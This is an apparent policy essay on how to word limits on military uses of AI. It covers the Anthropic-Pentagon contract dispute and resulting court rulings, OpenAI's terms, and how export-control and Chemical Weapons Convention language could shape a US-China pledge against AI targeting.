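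The department and Anthropic had reason to disagree over the wording even if the department never meant to do what Anthropic wanted to exclude, because the two texts permit different things. Defense Department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not rule out every weapon that chooses its own targets. Buying commercial data about Americans can also be lawful. An "all lawful uses" clause allows such weapons and purchases when they are lawful, and it allows more whenever Congress or the department relaxes the rules. Anthropic's exclusions would have stayed the same unless the company agreed to change them.

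The exclusions were less precise than they looked. A drone that finds a target and waits three seconds for an operator to object formally has a human involved, and "mass" surveillance has no obvious minimum number of people. Anthropic would have had to settle such questions with the department, whose operations it could not fully see, and these were the cases where the department worried most about supplier vetoes.

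### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. The extracts it published allow use "for all lawful purposes", but state that its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read alone, this restriction adds almost nothing, because it applies only where human control is already required. OpenAI argued that the contract referred to the laws and policies in force at the time, so later changes would not loosen it. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards in place and involve staff with security clearances.

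The surveillance wording drew criticism, and within days OpenAI announced an amendment stating that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment also covered deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial suppliers, which addressed one of Amodei's main concerns. The word "intentionally" could still allow surveillance that is a by-product of something else. Even so, the department had accepted a restriction on a specific activity, similar to what it had refused Anthropic. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, according to Axios.

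OpenAI's condition that its models run only in the cloud may limit autonomous weapons more effectively than the sentence that addresses them directly, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. But a cloud model can still choose targets and send the coordinates to a weapon, since the condition mainly restricts where the model runs.

### The court rulings

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government had used that label mainly against foreign suppliers it suspected of sabotage or spying. The department relied on two statutes for the designation, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

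The courts have disagreed. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, and in August that court ruled that the designation under one statute was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, according to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

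The appeals court's reasoning is a problem for any developer that wants to enforce a restriction on military use. Meta could not enforce its clause because it had no control over the copies of Llama. Anthropic kept some control over Claude, and the government successfully used that control as a reason to exclude it. The two cases were about whether the government could penalise Anthropic, so neither court had to decide which weapons are "fully autonomous" or how much surveillance is "mass".

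## Which parts of these clauses carry over to a ban on particular AI uses?

A ban on particular military uses of AI could reuse much of the wording of these clauses, but not all of the procedure around it. Two governments that agreed to such a ban would face the question Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about, which is what an army may do with a model it already has. Export law has rarely dealt with that question, because export clauses regulate a company that is about to supply someone else.

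### A seller's duty and a state's promise

An export clause puts the duties on the seller, while the foreign buyer who might misuse the goods has promised little that officials can enforce. In a pledge between states, each government makes a promise about its own armed forces, and there may be no seller.

A test of knowledge loses its purpose when a government is restricting its own army's use of AI. Export law includes the test because it would be harsh to punish a company for what a customer hid from it. A government does not need that protection, because it can find out what its own units are doing. International law also generally holds a state responsible for its soldiers' acts, even when they exceed their orders. A pledge that covered only "known" uses would give a defence ministry a reason not to ask its commanders how they use AI.

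Licensing has no obvious place either. Export licensing works because the official who decides is independent of the seller and can refuse. If an army wants to use a model for a forbidden purpose, the only authority that could license it is the government that agreed to the ban. The other government would probably treat such a licence as a breach.

The armed forces also have a different role in a pledge, where they belong to the parties making the promise, than in export law, where they are the customer that officials want to keep from getting the goods. A pledge that banned all use by "military end users" would stop both armies from using AI for anything, including payroll, and neither government would sign it. The pledge therefore has to set its limits almost entirely through its definition of the forbidden use.

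The United States and China have already made two pledges of this type. In Lima in 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Very few people in either country could make that decision, and it is fairly clear what would break the promise. The Shenzhen pledge of November 2026 is much wider. AsiaOne reports that Bessent also said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which leaves both "autonomous" and "major" undefined.

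The governments may get a chance to be more specific. They agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Duties on sellers could still support a government's pledge not to use AI in a certain way. The government can also forbid its companies to supply AI to anyone else for that use, and the export model fits such a ban well. So it makes sense to judge each element of the clauses twice, once for the pledge and once for the supply ban.

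### The elements one by one

| Element | In a rule for companies | In a pledge between states |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a list of military items | Carries over | With changes: both sides need the same fixed list |
| Named functions | Carries over | Carries over |
| Named users | Carries over | With changes: shows whose acts count |
| "Supports or contributes to" | With changes: has to specify how directly | Does not carry over |
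| Knowledge | Carries over | Does not carry over |
| Notice by letter | Carries over | With changes: becomes a question between governments |
| Illustrative examples | Carries over | With changes: needs permitted uses too |
| Civilian exemptions | Carries over | With changes: has to exempt harmless military uses |
| Checks | With changes: better for hosted models than for downloads | Only in part |

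The American definition is precise because it refers to eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, which names such things as fully automatic firearms up to .50 calibre. If a pledge referred to "each party's munitions list", either government could narrow its promise by deleting an entry, so the two would have to agree on a fixed list in an annex. Like the American clause, even a shared list would not cover a model that works out which houses soldiers should search.

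Named functions fill that gap. "Targeting" names a task, so the word applies whether a radar, a language model or an officer does it. The examples in the outbound investment rule show that American officials are willing to write such a list for AI. Named functions need the least adaptation of all the elements, although people can still argue about where a function begins and ends.

A list of users could establish whose conduct a government is responsible for. The list would have to be open-ended, like the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of military-intelligence bodies. Otherwise an army could avoid the ban by handing its targeting to a contractor or a civilian spy agency. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This definition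 is easy to apply, but it covers X-ray software at a military hospital and may exclude systems used by a civilian spy agency.

"Supports or contributes to" is the phrase most worth leaving out of a ban. An overly broad verb in an export rule costs companies some sales, but in a pledge between two rival governments it would put both in breach on the first day, because an army's maps, weather forecasts and translation software all contribute to choosing targets. Each government could then accuse the other of a violation whenever it suited. BIS could narrow the phrase to "direct facilitation" because it was interpreting its own rule, but two rivals have no shared office that could do the same.

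An is-informed letter binds its recipient when it arrives. The closest equivalent between Washington and Beijing is the channel for AI-related incidents that ABC News reported in September. One side could use it to ask whether a particular system breaks the pledge. But the other side could disagree, and asking might reveal how the sender had learned of the system.

Examples carry over more easily. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 744* (2003), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is the best model because its eight examples for the microprocessor rule explain the military uses of a general-purpose product. But it lists only forbidden uses, such as electronic warfare systems. Sellers can ask BIS about unclear cases, whereas a rival government that is unsure may assume the worst, so a pledge should also give examples of military uses that remain allowed.

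The same is true of exemptions. BIS relaxes its policy of refusing exports to Russian and Belarusian military buyers only for basic food and medicine, and its rule on rented chips exempts recommender systems. Those exemptions protect trade, but a ban on a military function barely affects civilians, and the people who need exemptions are soldiers who use AI for payroll, medical care or finding survivors.

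End-use checks are weak in export law and would be weaker in a pledge. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), end-use verification for chips consists mainly of screening before the sale. The seller or an official compares the declared use with the customer's line of business. This can flag a bakery that orders a supercomputer, but it doesn't help with an army, because any military use fits an army's line of business. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chip controls depend on someone being able to verify the end use after the sale, but provide no way to do so. Officials struggled to agree even on the 2004 understanding between the two countries, which concerned visits to check goods at buyers' premises, and visits to rooms where officers choose targets would be far harder to arrange.

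### A first draft and three cases

To see how the elements behave together, take one function, target identification, and write it up in export-control form:

> No one may supply an AI model, or give access to one, without a licence if they know that a military end user intends it, entirely or in part, for target identification or for work that supports or contributes to target identification. "Target identification" means finding, classifying or selecting a person, object or place for attack.

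A hospital uses a model to find urgent X-rays and move them to the front of the queue. The model classifies people, but nobody is going to attack them, so the supplier needs no licence. A military hospital could use it too. On any reading that requires a direct contribution to targeting, healing soldiers does not count, even if some of them are drone operators. The draft gives the right answer in this case, as would almost any other draft.

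Suppose a satellite company has a model that labels ships, vehicles and buildings in photographs taken from space, and its customers include insurers, port operators and an army. If the company knows that the army uses the labels even partly to choose targets, it needs a licence to serve the army. If the army has asked for flood maps and nothing looks suspicious, the company does not need a licence, and it has a commercial reason not to ask further questions.

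The draft is also too broad for this case. An officer who picks a bridge to bomb will have looked at a map first, so the maps contribute to target identification. Deleting "supports or contributes to" would help, but it would leave the harder question of whether the model found a tank "for attack" if an officer decided an hour later to attack it. The company's engineers would say that the model finds tanks the same way it finds tractors.

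**An army builds a logistics planner.** Army engineers download an open-weight model, adapt it on their own computers and use it to schedule deliveries of fuel and ammunition. The planner seems to be outside the definition because it does not choose what to attack. If it also recommends destroying a bridge to slow the enemy's supplies, it has selected a place for attack. The draft's licence requirement would still apply to no one, because nobody supplied the model to the army in any ordinary sense and whoever published it knew nothing about the bridge.

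### The clause revised

A version for two states might read:

> Neither party's armed forces, nor anyone acting for them, will use an AI system to select or propose a particular person, object or place for attack, including by ranking possible targets. Making maps, treating patients and planning supplies remain permitted if the system does not also propose something to attack. This rule does not apply to intercepting munitions in flight. Each party will answer the other's written questions about a particular system within 30 days.

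The first change makes the pledge bind the armed forces instead of the supplier. The pledge now covers the logistics planner from the moment it proposes the bridge, wherever its weights came from. But the satellite company no longer has to ask what its client is doing, so the government loses its best source of information. The government also remains free to sell targeting software to a third country. Each party could fix both problems by keeping something like the first draft as a domestic rule for its companies.

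Without a knowledge requirement, a ministry cannot excuse a violation by saying that it did not know what its own army was doing or that the violation was an honest mistake. If one battery commander asks a chatbot which of two farmhouses to shell, the state has broken its promise, even if it had forbidden such questions. A cautious government might want a way to report and correct such cases before the other side treats them as policy.

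Replacing "supports or contributes to" with "select or propose" permits the satellite company's ordinary work. An army may use the company's labels to count tanks, and breaks the pledge only if a service then ranks the tanks for attack. This change also makes the revised text easiest to evade. A model could label every armoured vehicle in a valley, an ordinary spreadsheet could sort them by distance, and an officer could approve the first ten. The army would effectively have an AI-made target list, even though no AI system had ranked or proposed anything. A wider verb would catch this but would also cover the company's maps again, and no wording seems to avoid that tradeoff.

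The permitted examples make the hospital's position certain and reassure an army that most of its planning software is allowed. Someone evading the ban could copy their wording to label a prohibited system, but the condition attached to the examples limits this because it depends on what a system produces rather than its name. The exception for munitions in flight exists because ships and bases have to shoot down missiles faster than a person can select them as targets. It will also cause problems, because a drone that circles for an hour before attacking is arguably a munition in flight, yet the people watching it may have time to decide whether to shoot it down.

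Finally, the 30-day answer replaces the letter from BIS. It lets the parties raise a doubt before it becomes an accusation, and over the years the answers could build up into something like BIS's published FAQs. A false answer would have few consequences at first, but if it were later shown to be false, it would be useful evidence of bad faith.

An army that already relies on AI to recognise targets would probably refuse a complete ban. Negotiators could instead follow the Shenzhen approach and require a human to make the decision. They would still have to define the decision, and they would also need a way to show that the human did more than press a button.

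### Defining weaponisation by its effects

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy has never settled what "AI weaponization" means and has fallen back on computing power because officials can count it. Computing thresholds therefore miss the systems that matter in battle. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Training models on *Zhousidun*, a dataset compiled in China, to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers also takes little computing.

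Their definition applies if someone intentionally uses an AI system to produce certain effects, or if the system has an "objective immediate capability" to produce them, whatever its developer intended. The effects are physical, digital or psychological harm, an asymmetric advantage in conflict, and material help towards either. Psychological harm here includes propaganda or faked messages on a scale meant to incite violence or disrupt civic life.

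Two of these terms have precise meanings. An asymmetric advantage is one that could plausibly change the outcome of a war, which excludes routine efficiency gains. Material help means greatly reducing the skill, time or resources an attack needs, and it must be available immediately or after cheap modifications. A crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can recognise military targets is therefore not weaponised. China's suspended rule on AI "with potential military uses" has no such limit and could easily cover the crop model.

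Gupta and Reddie support their approach with the law of armed conflict, which requires states to review new weapons based on their expected use and effects. Under that law, a virus or a piece of code can be a weapon. An army cannot escape the rules by calling its system a spreadsheet, because if the labels, sorting and tick boxes together speed up an attack, the effect is the same. This is an advantage over the revised clause.

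The results for the three cases differ, however. The satellite company's model may count as weaponised before any army becomes a client, because it can already find warships. The logistics planner, which the clause permits, could also count, since Gupta and Reddie mention logistics optimisation as a possible source of asymmetric advantage. That would depend on how well it works. It would be a weapon if it let a small force outlast a large one, but not if it only saved a few lorry journeys, and its makers may not find out which it does until there is a war.

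The hospital is safe if it uses a specialised X-ray model. If it uses a general model that can read aerial photographs just as well, the capability test could count that model as weaponised even though the hospital has done nothing wrong. Gupta and Reddie say that their definition can exclude a large model in benign use when there are no credible scenarios for misuse. Such scenarios nearly always exist for today's strongest general models, so for those models the definition is no longer a rule about use. The definition also gets broader without anyone amending it, because it excludes the crop model only as long as retraining that model is expensive.

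Gupta and Reddie would make the definition workable by testing systems on specific tasks. For target recognition, an evaluator might give a system satellite images degraded as they would be by a damaged sensor, then count how many targets it found and how many it got wrong. A US government centre would design the tests and run them on secure public computers, and Commerce would adjust its export thresholds to fit the results. This could help sellers, who would learn in advance whether a product exceeded the thresholds. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers can tune their systems to a test and that a central evaluator can become a bottleneck.

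The tests would be hard to apply between rivals, because China will not send its targeting models to an American laboratory, nor will the United States send its own to a Chinese one. If both armies already have systems that pass the capability test, a pledge not to possess weaponised AI would require them to give up much more than a particular use. The effects-based definition looks more useful for domestic licensing than for a treaty, although negotiators could borrow its limit on cheap modifications if a treaty ever had to cover what a system *could* do.

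### Purposes not prohibited

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better precedent for states because its members make promises about their own conduct. It also covers goods that have ordinary uses. In the text published by the OPCW, which implements the convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and that exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

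The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for four kinds of purpose: peaceful ones such as farming, medicine and research; protection against chemical weapons; military purposes that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control. An army can therefore use a toxic rocket fuel. The convention's lists of chemicals determine what inspectors monitor. An unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone intends to poison people with it, so a government cannot escape the ban by inventing a new one.

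A rule can permit or prohibit the same item depending on its use. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas for riot control but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The convention's 193 members have accepted this distinction.

An AI version might forbid armed forces to develop or hold AI systems for selecting targets, treat any system capable of it as forbidden by default, and then list the permitted purposes: medicine, mapping, supply, and defence against incoming missiles. All three test cases would be forbidden by default and then permitted by the list, though the satellite company would be covered only to the extent that its army client kept to mapping. One advantage over the revised clause is that a government that wanted to keep a capable system would have to explain what it was for. The disadvantage, as with BIS's recommender exemption, is that any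 harmless purpose the drafters forget becomes illegal.

The words about types and quantities are the cleverest part of the formula and the hardest to apply to AI. They let an inspector check a declared purpose against something physical. If a country says it needs a poison for medical research but holds forty tonnes of it, the amount is evidence against the claim. An AI model offers no comparable quantity to check, because one copy can serve both a hospital and a general, and a second copy costs almost nothing.

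The term "types" carries over a little better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a limit on specialised military models might be written as a limit on training data, such as data about weapons. A company that says it monitors harbours for insurers would then need to explain why its training data consisted of labelled images of radar masts on destroyers. But the same paper warns that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks, and inspectors who watch large data centres would not see it. A general model could also have learned what it needs from ordinary photographs.

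The convention's formula is backed by institutions. Members declare their stockpiles and production sites, and the organisation verifies their destruction. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how the Director-General can issue a challenge inspection, and how the members' conference can restrict or suspend the rights of a state that does not fix a problem. AI has no equivalent of any of these. AI targeting also does not provoke the shared revulsion that poison gas does, and some soldiers argue that better recognition would spare civilians.

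Even so, intent has often been provable only after an attack. Chlorine, for example, is a common industrial chemical, and in 2021 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of it on the town of Saraqib in 2018. The wording of the ban covered that attack but did not prevent it.

### Can any wording constrain a general model?

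A sceptic can go further and argue that the drafting doesn't matter, because the use being regulated takes a few seconds inside a computer and leaves the model unchanged. The same weights can sort X-rays and then targets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is otherwise hopeful about building checks into chips, says that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

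Arms control inspectors have usually had something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz cite two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside although a treaty banned only the first. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. No such measurement exists for an AI model's purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer parallel, since it still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the mixture of governments and companies involved, the global spread of the necessary skills, and the fact that most of the research also has civilian uses. They think military AI will probably be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly, its supply chains are complex, and its civilian and military applications are difficult to tell apart.

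The sceptic also objects that an army could honour the pledge in peacetime and drop it on the first day of a war, since it would not need to build a factory or a stockpile first. A government that kept its word would then start the war at a disadvantage. Rules about conduct tend to act late, too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that existing prohibitions address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". On this view, governments should restrict capable models instead of trying to describe their uses.

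Regulating the model instead of its uses also has problems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that a general model's many applications share only technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power behind it. These features are poor guides to harm, so the paper concludes that rules aimed at the model are broad but shallow, and it recommends regulating uses and their impact. For targeting, a limit on large models would miss the tiny ones on Ukrainian drones and would not affect weights that anyone can already download.

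An army's use of a model leaves traces even if the model does not. To rely on AI for targeting, an army has to connect it to cameras and weapons, write manuals, buy equipment, train operators and practise, so hundreds of people would know. Some traces have become public without any inspection. Chinese units advertised for Nvidia chips by model number, and researchers at a Chinese military academy published a paper about their version of Llama. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as useful for many kinds of rule. According to the analysis of chip-based guarantees, states may often trust their intelligence services to find the relevant military sites, so that nobody has to monitor civilian computers.

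This also weakens the argument about the first day of a war. An army can switch a model to a new task in seconds, but soldiers who have never used it for that task will use it badly, and commanders may not trust it. A government that wanted to be ready would have to rehearse, and another government might notice. The danger remains, particularly if the army uses a nearly identical system for maps every day.

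The reply is much weaker for uses that need few people and no special equipment, and a ban on them would rest mostly on trust. If a dozen officers ask a general model to look for flaws in a power grid's software, an outsider would see almost nothing until the attack, and perhaps not even then. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes a similar concession about risky applications not tied to any visible site.

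How easily a banned use could be detected depends more on the military function than on the AI model. The nuclear pledge that the United States and China made in Lima concerns an activity that both militaries already organise, guard and rehearse, and that each has watched the other carry out for decades. Target identification falls in between, since an army-wide system would be hard to hide but a single officer's question to a chatbot would be impossible to find. "Any military decisions", the phrase Bessent used about Shenzhen, covers both of these and thousands of trivial decisions.
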